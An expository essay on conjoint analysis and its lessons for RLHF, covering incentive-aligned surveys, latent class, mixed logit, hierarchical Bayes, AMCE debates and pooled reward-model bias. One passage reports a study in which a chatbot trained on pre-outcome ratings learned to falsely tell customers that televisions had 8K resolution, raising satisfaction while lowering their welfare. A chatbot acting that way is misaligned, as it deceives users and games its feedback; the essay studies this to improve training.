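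The direct method is to pick one of the respondent's choices at random and carry it out. A person who chose a 12-euro pizza in that question gets the pizza and pays 12 euros from the money the researchers provide. Any question could be the one that counts, so the best strategy is to answer each one truthfully. But the researchers must be able to supply every product in the survey, which is difficult if most of them are invented.

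Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, showed how to give respondents a reason to answer truthfully using only one real product. The researchers use the survey answers to estimate the most that a respondent would pay for this product, and then draw a price at random. The respondent buys the product at that price only if it is below the estimate. Suppose a music player is worth 120 euros to someone. If exaggerated answers raise the estimate to 160 and the price drawn is 150, this person pays 150 euros for something worth 120. If the answers lower the estimate to 80 and the price drawn is 90, the person misses the chance to buy the player for 30 euros less than it is worth to them. The estimate affects whether the sale happens but not the price, so respondents gain nothing by misstating their preferences.

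The third method uses a list of real products that respondents can't see during the survey. Afterwards, the researchers calculate which product on the list each respondent should like most, and that product is the respondent's prize. In large studies, usually only a few randomly selected respondents receive a prize.

Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis*, tested the direct method in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. They used the part-worths to predict which of 20 dinners, if any, each person would then choose. The first prediction was right for 48% of the people whose survey answers had consequences and for 26% of the others. Allowing two guesses raised the first figure to 59% but left the second at 26%. With snacks, the figures were 18% and 13% for one guess, and 36% and 16% for two. People whose answers had consequences were also more sensitive to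 price. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain.

Later results vary widely. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) lists comparisons from nine earlier publications. The largest gain in hit rate, from 14% to 62% for digital cameras, came from groups of about 23 people. Gains were much smaller in the two comparisons with the most people, from 24% to 33% for smartwatches (Hauser and colleagues, 2019) and from 49% to 59% for music streaming (Wlömert and Eggers, *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, 2016).

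Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues also ran their own experiments to test whether incentives still help in adaptive choice-based conjoint, which tailors the questions to each respondent. In the experiment that tested all four combinations, 422 people in Germany answered questions about food processors. Everyone had a 1 in 30 chance of receiving a food processor and whatever was left of a 400-euro budget. Only the holdout choices could determine the prize in the hypothetical groups, while the survey answers could also determine it in the incentive-aligned groups.

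| Survey | Average hit rate | Average share error in a new sample, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, hypothetical | 22.5% | 9.4 |
| Standard, incentive-aligned | 32.4% | 8.6 |
| Adaptive, hypothetical | 37.6% | 7.1 |
| Adaptive, incentive-aligned | 45.7% | 6.8 |

Guessing would have produced a hit rate of about 14%. Incentives added 8 to 10 percentage points to the hit rate, and the adaptive format added 13 to 15. Adaptive interviews take longer, so part of their advantage may come from collecting more information. Combining incentives with the adaptive format also produced the highest hit rate in experiments with pizzas and PlayStation bundles. But the combination predicted fewer than half of the food processor choices that people made just after the survey.

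The last column shows the error in using the part-worths to predict the choices of people who had not taken the conjoint survey. Incentives reduced this error by less than a point, so a company that only needs to predict market shares may gain little from offering them.

The most comprehensive estimate comes from *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025), a meta-analysis of 134 effect sizes from 34 articles with 12,980 participants. Incentive alignment raised the hit rate by 12%. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative increase, which would raise a hit rate of 30% to about 34%, or an increase of 12 percentage points, which would raise it to 42%. Percentage points fit the larger experiments better, because their gains of 8 to 10 points are relative increases of 20% to 45%.

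Schramm found that incentives had larger effects for durable goods and services than for everyday products, and when respondents had a better chance of receiving the prize. Indirect methods, which base the prize on estimated values, worked as well as the direct one. *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, an announcement from the Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg department behind the research, adds that incentives were more effective with adaptive surveys. In the food processor experiment, however, incentives helped both kinds of survey by about the same amount.

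Incentives also seem to make people think a little longer. Across the four experiments by Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues, people spent about 5% more time on each task when their answers had consequences. This agrees with the Swiss evidence that attention improves the estimates, although showing profiles in pairs increased the time much more, without any payment.

### Market shares and later adoption

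In most of these incentive studies, people choose minutes after the survey, from products the researcher selected. Companies want to know what people will buy months later, when shops, advertising and habit also influence them.

In 2009, *CBC vs. ACBC*, by Chapman, Alford and colleagues at Microsoft and several partner firms, reported a rare comparison of survey forecasts with actual sales. Microsoft was about to launch a computer accessory when a competitor released one with a better specification at the same price. The company decided to improve its product only if fewer than 25% of customers would prefer it to the rival. The researchers gave 400 US computer users both a standard choice survey and an adaptive one. The standard survey predicted that 43.5% would prefer Microsoft's product, and the adaptive survey predicted 33.0%. Six months later, Microsoft's product had 34.6% of the two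 products' combined sales. Either survey would have led the company to the right decision, and the adaptive forecast was off by less than 2 points.

The same surveys were poor at predicting individuals' choices. At the end, 100 respondents could choose either product for free. The standard survey predicted 56 of these choices correctly and the adaptive survey 53, compared with about 49 expected by chance. Microsoft's product was chosen by 53% of respondents, which is further from its later market share than either forecast. These were real choices but not purchases, and the respondents saw fuller descriptions of the products than in the survey.

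The forecasts were less impressive when the researchers added two other products. They adjusted the size of the part-worths until the best-selling product had its true share of about 40%, then compared the other three predicted shares with sales. The average error was 9.5 points for the standard survey and about 8 for the adaptive one. Dividing the remaining 60% equally among the three products would have given an average error of only 4.4 points. After the adjustment, both surveys also predicted a larger share for Microsoft's product than for its direct rival, which sold nearly twice as many units. The close match for the original two products may therefore have been partly luck, like the forecast for San Francisco's trains. Chapman and colleagues note that they meant to measure preference with everything else equal, which is never the case in a market.

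Wlömert and Eggers surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a new streaming service launched, then asked the same people five months after the launch whether they had adopted it. Incentive alignment improved predictions of adoption. So did dual response, a simpler change in which people first pick the best option and then say whether they would really buy it. Using both gave the most realistic estimates of what people would pay, but did not predict adoption any better than using one.

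Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues note that Wlömert and Eggers never carried out the promised transactions. Apparently, people gave better answers just because they believed their answers might count. The second question in dual response is also easy to add, and it addresses the problem in the Swiss and health studies, where people accepted too readily.

### Annotators don't live with the answer

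An annotator who compares two chatbot responses is even further from the consequences than a respondent in a hypothetical survey. An annotator who picks the better of two pieces of tax advice gets the same pay either way, and someone else may file a tax return based on that advice. Standard RLHF data don't include the outcome for that person.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a chatbot that learns from ratings given before the consequences. The chatbot advised customers choosing among three products whose features they couldn't see. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature got −1. If the purchase had the feature, the customer's utility was the lowest available price for a product with that feature divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $100 when $80 would have been enough got 0.8.

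With standard RLHF, customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation rose steadily, while their utility fell below zero, meaning that the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did. The researchers found the same split between satisfaction and utility for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

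The researchers then changed only the timing of the feedback. A language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator saw this outcome before judging the conversation. Utility and satisfaction now rose together, and the chatbot said that no television met the requirement. False promises no longer raised the chatbot's ratings, because the simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said about the product.

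The size of the effect may differ in current systems, because the chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, and another language model simulated both the customers and the evaluators in training. An online study with human participants also found that the chatbots trained with hindsight led to better outcomes and higher satisfaction.

Hindsight and incentive alignment solve different problems. Incentives give people a reason to think carefully about what they already know. The customer in the television example could have thought carefully and still been wrong, because the chatbot was the only source of information. A bonus for careful work might help an annotator catch a clumsy answer but not a plausible lie. Annotators need to check the facts or see what happened afterwards to detect such a lie.

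Developers also replace some annotators with language models, which may misjudge users in other ways. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, sorted them into four levels of engagement, and asked four families of language models to write answers aimed at each level. When asked for higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, emotional appeal and memorable expression were associated with more votes, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer.

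The researchers also trained a predictor to recognise the target level of the AI-written answers from such features, then applied it to real answers. Its predictions correlated weakly and negatively with the real levels (between −0.04 and −0.10), so they did not help find the answers that people had voted for. The experiment tested what language models write and did not test how a reward model scores answers. Votes are also a limited benchmark, because a good joke can get more votes than sound medical advice. The result therefore shows that the models misjudged what attracts votes, but not that their answers were less useful.

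Human annotators can also misjudge what users need if they have little direct contact with them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared annotators inside an organisation with external ones who had only indirect contact with the people requesting the data. Both groups corrected a chatbot that looks up passages before it answers. The paper reports that both groups cared equally about correcting the final answer, but external annotators placed less importance than internal ones on correcting the choice of passages. The study had only 7 internal and 24 external annotators, so this is weak evidence. The Swiss university sample is much stronger evidence that the wrong respondents can give misleading answers to a well-designed survey.

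Annotators may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives routine factual answers and standard greetings as likely cases. In the PRISM data, people's ratings of identical content covered the entire scale. Some of this spread may come from people using the scale differently, but careless or arbitrary answers would look the same.

One way to close the gap between annotators and users is to collect preferences from the users themselves. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a method in which a chatbot shows its user two responses and records which one the user prefers. Because users care about the questions they ask, they have some of the motivation that incentive alignment tries to create. But many will click on either response just to continue. The method therefore takes the two responses from models of different strength and tracks each user's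 choices over time. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often, while a careless one will pick each about half the time. The method then trains only on the choices of users who seem attentive.

This filter can remove the wrong people. A user who prefers the weaker model's short answers to the stronger model's long ones may look careless, even if every choice was deliberate. Removing such users would make the data look more consistent but would also make them less representative. Users usually choose an answer before acting on its advice, so they can reward a false promise as easily as the simulated customers did. To find out whether the advice worked, a developer would have to ask again later, as Wlömert and Eggers did five months after the launch.

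## How does conjoint analysis handle people who want different things?

Suppose half of a chatbot's users value accuracy at 3 logit units and the other half at 1. An accurate answer will beat an inaccurate one in 95% of comparisons in the first half and 73% in the second, or 84% overall. A model with one set of part-worths for everybody would fit that 84% with a value of 1.67, which is wrong for both halves and lower than their average of 2.

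Conjoint researchers have four main ways to deal with differences in what people want. They can analyse each person separately, sort people into segments, estimate how values are distributed across the population, or combine each person's answers with that distribution.

### Separate estimates for each person

Early conjoint researchers ran one regression per respondent. Write $y_i$ for the list of person $i$'s ratings and $X_i$ for the table of levels in the profiles that this person saw. The least squares part-worths are

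$$\hat\beta_i = (X_i^\top X_i)^{-1} X_i^\top y_i$$

The formula works only if the person rates at least as many profiles as there are numbers to estimate. Six attributes with three levels each require 13 numbers, two differences for each attribute plus one baseline. Eighteen ratings are enough to calculate them, but Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser point out that with so few ratings, small changes in the answers can change the estimates a great deal.

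Many companies worked close to this limit or beyond it. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) cites a 1989 survey of 1,062 commercial projects, more than half of which used least squares. The typical respondent made 16 judgments, but a study with eight three-level attributes has to estimate 17 numbers per person. Choices make the problem worse because they contain less information than ratings.

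### Latent classes

A latent class model, also called a finite mixture model, assumes that the population consists of a few segments, each with its own part-worths. Nobody knows beforehand who belongs to which segment. If segment $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the population and has part-worths $\beta_k$, the probability of person $i$'s answers is

$$P(y_i) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, P(y_i \mid \beta_k)$$

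The computer looks for the shares and part-worths that make everyone's answers most probable. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to segment $k$:

$$P(k \mid y_i) = \frac{\alpha_k\, P(y_i \mid \beta_k)}{\sum_m \alpha_m\, P(y_i \mid \beta_m)}$$

For example, two segments of equal size might value brevity at +2 and −2. A user compares two answers that differ only in length and picks the short one. People who like brevity do this 88% of the time and the others 12% of the time, so the user has an 88% chance of belonging to the segment that likes brevity. Weighting the two values by these chances gives an individual estimate of 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 2, or about 1.5. A second short pick raises the chance to 98% and the estimate to 1.9. But the estimate can never go above 2, even if this user values brevity at 4.

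The analyst must also decide how many segments to use. More segments always fit the data better, so analysts usually choose the number that minimises the Bayesian information criterion, $-2\ln L + p \ln n$, whose second term penalises extra segments. Here $L$ is the probability of the data under the model, $p$ is the number of estimated parameters and $n$ is the sample size.

The evidence that the segments are real types of people is weak. Krieger and colleagues applied two segmentation methods to the ratings in their car study. One method produced four groups of 29 to 35 students, and the other produced two groups, of 87 and 41. Andrews and colleagues used simulated respondents, so they knew the true number of groups. The criterion identified that number in 95 of 144 datasets, but in only 4 of the 16 where everyone belonged to a single group. People within that group still differed from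 each other, and the model needed extra segments to represent these differences.

### Mixed logit

If tastes vary gradually, a continuous distribution describes them more naturally than a few segments. In a mixed logit model, each person's part-worths come from a distribution across the population, usually a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The probability of person $i$'s choices is an average over that distribution:

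$$P(y_i) = \int \left[ \prod_t P(y_{it} \mid \beta) \right] f(\beta \mid \mu, \Sigma)\, d\beta$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the person's choice in question $t$, and each probability inside the brackets follows the logit formula. The integral has no simple solution, so the computer approximates it by drawing many sets of part-worths from a trial distribution, calculating how probable the person's choices are under each set, and averaging the results. The computer then adjusts $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to make the whole sample's choices as probable as possible.

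Suppose three draws of the value placed on brevity are −1, 1 and 3. The chances of picking the short answer are then 27%, 73% and 95%, which average 65%. The chances of picking it twice in a row are 7%, 53% and 91%, which average 50%. If everybody had the same 65% chance, the chance of two short picks would be only 42%. Repeated choices by the same people can therefore distinguish a divided population from one in which everyone is equally undecided, which single choices can't do.

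Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit model can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, given a suitable distribution. The analyst has to find that distribution. A normal distribution is awkward for price, for example, because it implies that some people would rather pay more. If the effect of a higher price has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, that share is 16%. Analysts often use a distribution that stays on one side of zero instead.

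Researchers may not be able to tell from the data whether segments or a continuous distribution describes people's preferences better. Zhu (2007), in *Consumer Preferences for Internet Services*, fitted both a latent class model and a mixed logit model to a choice-based survey and found that they fit equally well and predicted equally accurately.

### Hierarchical Bayes and shrinkage

Like mixed logit, hierarchical Bayes assumes that people's answers depend on their part-worths and that their part-worths come from a population distribution. It estimates the part-worths and the distribution together. The computer starts with a guess at the population mean and covariance, then draws part-worths for each person that are plausible given both that guess and the person's answers. Next it draws a new mean and covariance that are plausible given everybody's current part-worths, and it repeats the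 two steps thousands of times. Andrews and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds, discarded the first 2,500 and averaged the rest.

The result for each person is a compromise between that person's answers and the population. With a single part-worth, normal distributions and a known population, the compromise has an exact formula:

$$\tilde\beta_i = w\,\hat\beta_i + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

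Here $\hat\beta_i$ is the estimate from the person's own answers, and $s_i^2$ is its sampling variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if the person answered again. The population mean is $\mu$, and the variance between people is $\tau^2$.

Suppose people value brevity at 1.0 on average, with a variance of 0.5 between them. The estimate from one user's answers alone is 3.0, with a sampling variance of 1.5. The weight on the user's own answers is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, so the combined estimate is 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.5. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean "shrinkage". If the user gave ten times as many answers and the estimate from them was still 3.0, the sampling variance would fall to 0.15, the weight would rise to 0.77 and the combined estimate would be about 2.5.

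Values near 3.0 are rare in this population, and a few noisy answers can easily suggest 3.0 for a person whose true value is 1.5. Pulling the estimate halfway or more to the average is therefore reasonable, even though it may seem unfair to someone with unusual tastes. Shrinkage reduces the variance of the error from 1.5 to 0.375, while ignoring the person's answers and assuming the mean would give 0.5.

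Shrinkage does distort counts of how many people hold a preference. In this population, 8% of people dislike brevity, meaning their true value for it is below zero. The combined estimates vary much less than the true values, with a variance of 0.125 instead of 0.5, so only about 0.2% of them are below zero. An analyst who counted people using these estimates would miss nearly the whole minority. The estimated population distribution gives the right figure of 8%.

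The method can also pull estimates towards a value that nobody holds. If half of the users value brevity at 3 and the other half at −1, the mean is again 1.0, but the variance is 4. A user whose answers suggest 3.0 now gets an estimate of 2.5, although a latent class model would place this user in the group at 3 with near certainty. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen et al., 2017) presents a method for populations with distinct segments and some variation inside each.

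### Recovering individual values from few answers

Hierarchical Bayes is useful in practice because it can produce estimates for people who answered too few questions for a regression. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996) tested this in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* by randomly deleting some of each person's answers from a complete set of responses. The method could still recover individual part-worths and the differences between people when too few answers remained to fit least squares to each person separately. Their model also allowed for some people answering less consistently than others.

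They then worked out mathematically whether a fixed budget is better spent on more people or on more questions per person. If everyone sees the same profiles, the answer depends on how much people differ compared with how noisy their answers are. A simplified version of the calculation concerns the estimate of the population mean. With $n$ people and $m$ answers each, its variance is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}{n}$$

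where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of one answer. Take $\tau^2 = 0.5$, $\sigma^2 = 6$ and a budget of 1,000 answers. Asking 100 people ten questions each gives a variance of 0.011, and asking 250 people four questions each gives 0.008. In reality every extra respondent costs money to recruit, which favours longer questionnaires. Tiredness favours shorter ones, and the calculation by Lenk and colleagues leaves it out.

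Deleting answers can't show how close the estimates are to people's true values, because nobody knows those values. Andrews and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating datasets in which 150 consumers rated 18 or 27 profiles with six three-level attributes. The consumers in each dataset came from one, two or three groups, and random error made up either 5% or 35% of the variation in their ratings. The table shows the typical error in the estimated part-worths for the datasets with two or three groups. The true part-worths had a standard deviation of about 1.13.

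| Method | All datasets | 5% random error | 35% random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent classes | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Separate regressions | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| One model for everybody | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Latent classes and hierarchical Bayes did about equally well overall, though hierarchical Bayes was better with clean answers and latent classes with noisy ones. The separate regressions fitted the ratings best and estimated the part-worths badly, because they treated random error as preference. In the noisy datasets, real preferences produced only 65% of the variation in the ratings, but the separate regressions explained 81% of it. Their errors in these datasets were slightly larger than those of a model that ignored all differences between people.

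Andrews and colleagues expected latent classes to estimate individuals' preferences poorly, because no estimate can fall outside the range of the segments. The estimates did vary too little, with an average range of 2.0 compared with 3.2 for the true values and 2.9 for hierarchical Bayes. They were still accurate on average, but hierarchical Bayes is better for estimating how many people have extreme tastes.

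The simulation suits latent classes better than many real markets would. The groups' part-worths ranged from −1.7 to 1.7, while people within a group differed with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3, so a few segments could describe almost all the differences between people. The study also used ratings, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on choice data.

### Tests with real respondents

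Researchers had tried to improve on separate regressions before hierarchical Bayes was available. Green and Helsen (1989), in *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, tested two such attempts on 99 students looking at apartments. Michael Hagerty's method replaces each person's ratings with a weighted mix of ratings from people with similar answers, then runs the usual regression. Wagner Kamakura's method groups people into clusters chosen to best predict new answers. Each student rated 18 apartments for estimation and 16 more for testing.

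None of the eight versions compared was significantly better than the rest. Correlations between predicted and actual ratings were between 0.70 and 0.75 for every method. The methods picked each student's favourite out of eight apartments 53% to 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Separate regressions were near the top in one half of the sample, at 62%, but last in the other half, at 55%. Directly stated weights did as well as any other method.

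These results are weak evidence against pooling. With about 50 students in each half, a method would have needed a large advantage to stand out. Like the 1992 apartment study, the test was also easy because people mostly agree on which levels are better.

The car study by Krieger and colleagues was a harder test, because tastes in makes and colours differ. When each student's ratings were modelled separately, the predictions had an average correlation of about 0.7 with the students' answers about new cars. The correlation was 0.45 for both segmentation methods and 0.40 for a single model of everybody. Even the weights that students stated directly predicted better than the segments, with a correlation of 0.60.

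Separate regressions beat segments in this study but lost to them by a wide margin in the simulation. The shrinkage formula helps explain the difference. Each student rated 32 cars, about twice the number of values to be estimated, so the sampling variance was probably small and other people's answers could add little. The students' tastes in cars were also probably not clustered into a few tight groups like those of the simulated consumers. The two results are consistent if pooling helps when answers are few or noisy, and forcing people into segments hurts when they have answered enough questions to show their own tastes. Neither study with students included hierarchical Bayes, which adjusts the amount of pooling to the data.

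### Shrinkage without Bayesian sampling

Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, get a similar compromise by minimising a single quantity. For ratings it is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_i \sum_j \left(y_{ij} - x_{ij}^\top \beta_i\right)^2 + \sum_i (\beta_i - \mu)^\top D^{-1} (\beta_i - \mu)$$

The left-hand sum grows when the part-worths $\beta_i$ fit person $i$'s ratings badly, and the right-hand sum grows when those part-worths are far from the population mean $\mu$. The matrix $D$ sets how much each part-worth can vary between people, and the computer estimates it along with $\mu$ and every $\beta_i$. In the brevity example, this means finding the $b$ that minimises $(b-3)^2/1.5 + (b-1)^2/0.5$, which is again 1.5.

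The quantity is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a computer minimizing it won't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Fitting a latent class model can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so analysts have to try several starting points.

Evgeniou and colleagues' method differs from hierarchical Bayes mainly in how it sets the amount of shrinkage. In hierarchical Bayes, the amount depends partly on the priors that the analyst chooses for the population's mean and covariance. Evgeniou and colleagues choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, leaving out some answers and keeping the value that predicts them best. Their method did better overall than standard hierarchical Bayes in simulations and on real data, for both ratings and choices. But they were testing their own method against a version of hierarchical Bayes with vague priors, and a more carefully tuned Bayesian model might have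 done as well.

Later work has used other shrinkage targets. The method in *An Affine-Subspace Shrinkage Approach to Choice-Based Conjoint Estimation* shrinks people's part-worths towards a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, which it estimates from the data. For instance, if people who care more about accuracy usually care less about brevity, the estimates can move towards that pattern rather than all towards the same average person.

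### What an average effect can hide

Political scientists often skip all of these models and report the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. The AMCE of brevity is the average change in the chance that people pick an answer when it is short instead of long:

$$\text{AMCE} = E\left[\,Y_i(\text{short}, B;\, O) - Y_i(\text{long}, B;\, O)\,\right]$$

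$Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ picks the answer and 0 otherwise, $B$ is the answer's other attributes, and $O$ is the competing answer. The average is over people, other attributes and competing answers. Because the researcher assigns the levels at random, the difference between two percentages estimates the AMCE without any assumption about how people form their preferences.

Critics led by Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik object that readers take a positive AMCE to mean that most people prefer the level, when it doesn't show that. Suppose 100 people compare answers that are accurate or inaccurate and short or long, with all four combinations equally common. Sixty care mainly about accuracy and mildly prefer short answers. The other forty care mainly about length and want long answers.

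| | 60 people | 40 people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | Accurate short | Accurate long | |
| Next | Accurate long | Inaccurate long | |
| Next | Inaccurate short | Accurate short | |
| Least liked | Inaccurate long | Inaccurate short | |
| Chance of picking a short answer over a random competitor | 62.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Chance of picking a long answer over a random competitor | 37.5% | 75% | 52.5% |
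| Effect of brevity, in points | +25 | −50 | −5 |

The AMCE of brevity is −5 points, although 60% of people prefer short answers. (The calculation counts a pairing of identical answers as half a win.) Length decides every choice between a short and a long answer for the 40% who prefer long answers, but matters to the other 60% only when the answers are equally accurate. The AMCE therefore mixes how many people prefer a level with how strongly they prefer it, as does a reward model that pools everyone's comparisons.

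The AMCE doesn't measure how often short answers beat long ones in direct contests either. Of the four possible contests, the short answer wins three by 60 votes to 40. When it is inaccurate and the long answer is accurate, it loses by 100 to 0. The short answer therefore wins most of the contests but receives only 45% of the votes.

Defenders of the AMCE, including the three people who introduced it, accept this arithmetic. They reply that the AMCE measures the average effect on a candidate's share of the vote, which election researchers want to know. They also see an advantage in combining how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, because real candidates rarely differ in only one respect. Suppose 90% of people prefer straight quotation marks to curly ones, but this affects their choice only when two answers are otherwise identical. Reporting that 90% favour straight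 marks would make punctuation seem important, while an AMCE close to zero would correctly show that it hardly affects anyone's choices.

In *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the controversy, Imai (2020) concludes that the two sides agree about what the AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is the right quantity for studying elections. The right quantity depends on the question. A party that wants more votes under proportional representation can use an average effect on vote share. A candidate who needs a majority may care more about the chance of winning, and someone who wants to describe public opinion may want to know how many people prefer each level. Strength here means only how often a level decides a choice, so the forty people in the example might not mind much which answer they get.

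The AMCE also depends on which profiles the researcher shows, a problem that de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai have studied. If 90% of the answers in the example are accurate instead of half, two competing answers are usually equally accurate, so the sixty people who mildly prefer brevity choose by length much more often. The AMCE then changes from −5 to about +5 points, although nobody's preferences have changed. In his slides, Imai warns researchers against making all levels equally common without a reason.

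Respondents see only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so estimating how many people prefer a level, or how often a candidate would win, requires a model of individual preferences. Some of the AMCE's supporters have also worked on such models. Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021) write that the standard approach has "important limitations" for studying differences between respondents, and they propose estimating these differences with a model from educational testing. In the example, a latent class model could estimate the preferences of the sixty and the forty separately if each person answered enough questions to show which group they were in.

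## Can reward models learn these differences from a few comparisons each?

Reward models usually learn from pooled comparisons with no record of who made them. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 logit unit, and the other 30% prefer B by 3 units. Giving everyone A instead of B changes average utility by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. But the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time, so A wins about 53% of all comparisons. A reward model trained on these picks scores A about 0.1 higher than B.

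*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a general version of this example to show how large the error can get. The second group could dislike A by 10 units or by 1,000, and A would still win 51% of comparisons, because someone in that group can't do more than reject it every time.

### Strong preferences count for less

Aouad and colleagues work out what a pooled model learns when utility is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. If $\beta$ is one person's list of part-worths, the fitted weights point in the same direction as

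$$E\left[\,w(\beta)\,\beta\,\right], \qquad w(\beta) = E\left[\,p(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the chance that this person picks the first response in a random pair. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.197 for someone who prefers one response by 1 unit and 0.045 for someone who prefers it by 3. People with strong preferences therefore get less weight per unit of utility.

Suppose half of the users value accuracy at 2 and brevity at −1, and the other half value accuracy at 0 and brevity at 1. The average values are 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. But a pooled model gives less weight to the first half because their preferences are stronger. If the two feature differences are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the first half gets a weight of 0.14 and the second half gets 0.21. The model's coefficient for brevity is therefore nearly a quarter of its coefficient for accuracy.

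*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of voting. With unlimited data, direct preference optimisation ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. This can favour a response that nobody likes much. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and the medium one only 1, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others.

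The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer includes, much as the average effects in political science depend on the mix of profiles. In another of their examples, raising a third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals in 5,101 people's answers to a Pew survey question about buying an electric car, although they chose the question to illustrate the problem.

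### What one anonymous answer leaves open

If A wins 53% of comparisons, everyone may prefer A very slightly. Or the population may consist of the 70% and 30% groups from the first example. Or about 5% of people may prefer A while everyone else has no preference and clicks at random because the form requires an answer. A developer might want to collect more data in the first case, personalise the chatbot in the second and let annotators skip the question in the third.

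*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of pooled picks can distinguish these cases, and works out what extra data would. One remedy is to ask the same person the same question twice. In the 70/30 example, two people give different answers 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 30% of the time. If everyone had the same slight preference, both figures would be 50%, so the gap measures lasting disagreement between people. Letting annotators decline to choose shows how many have no preference.

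The calculation assumes that people's second answer doesn't depend on remembering their first. People who remember their answer will probably repeat it, which makes disagreement look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary answers per question as well as the repeated ones. HelpSteer2-Preference had three to five judgments for most pairs.

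### What a third response adds

Asking each person to choose among three responses instead of two also helps. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one comparison between two responses per person isn't enough to learn how values are distributed. If half of a population has part-worths $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$, each response wins exactly 50% of its comparisons whatever $\beta$ is, just as it would if nobody had any preferences.

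Suppose half the users gain 2 units of utility with each step from long to medium to short, and the other half lose 2. Every pair of answers still splits users 50:50. But if each user picks a favorite from all three, 44% choose the short answer, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third.

The econometricians Jeremy Fox, Kyoo il Kim, Stephen Ryan and Patrick Bajari proved in 2012 that choices among three or more options can reveal the whole distribution of part-worths. Their theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary freely, that people's values are unrelated to the questions they see, and that the number of people is unlimited. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to language models. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues reach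 the same conclusion for a probit model with correlated random terms. Best-of-three choices can show that people who like one response also tend to like another, which pairwise choices can't show.

In a simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues invented three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated person choose once among short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". They trained several copies of a language model with EM-DPO, which works like latent class analysis. EM-DPO estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type, retrains each copy on everyone's answers weighted by these probabilities, and repeats. The table shows how often the copy that suited each type best picked the phrase that people of that type preferred.

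| Training | Type 1 | Opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody, pairs | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models with known types and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

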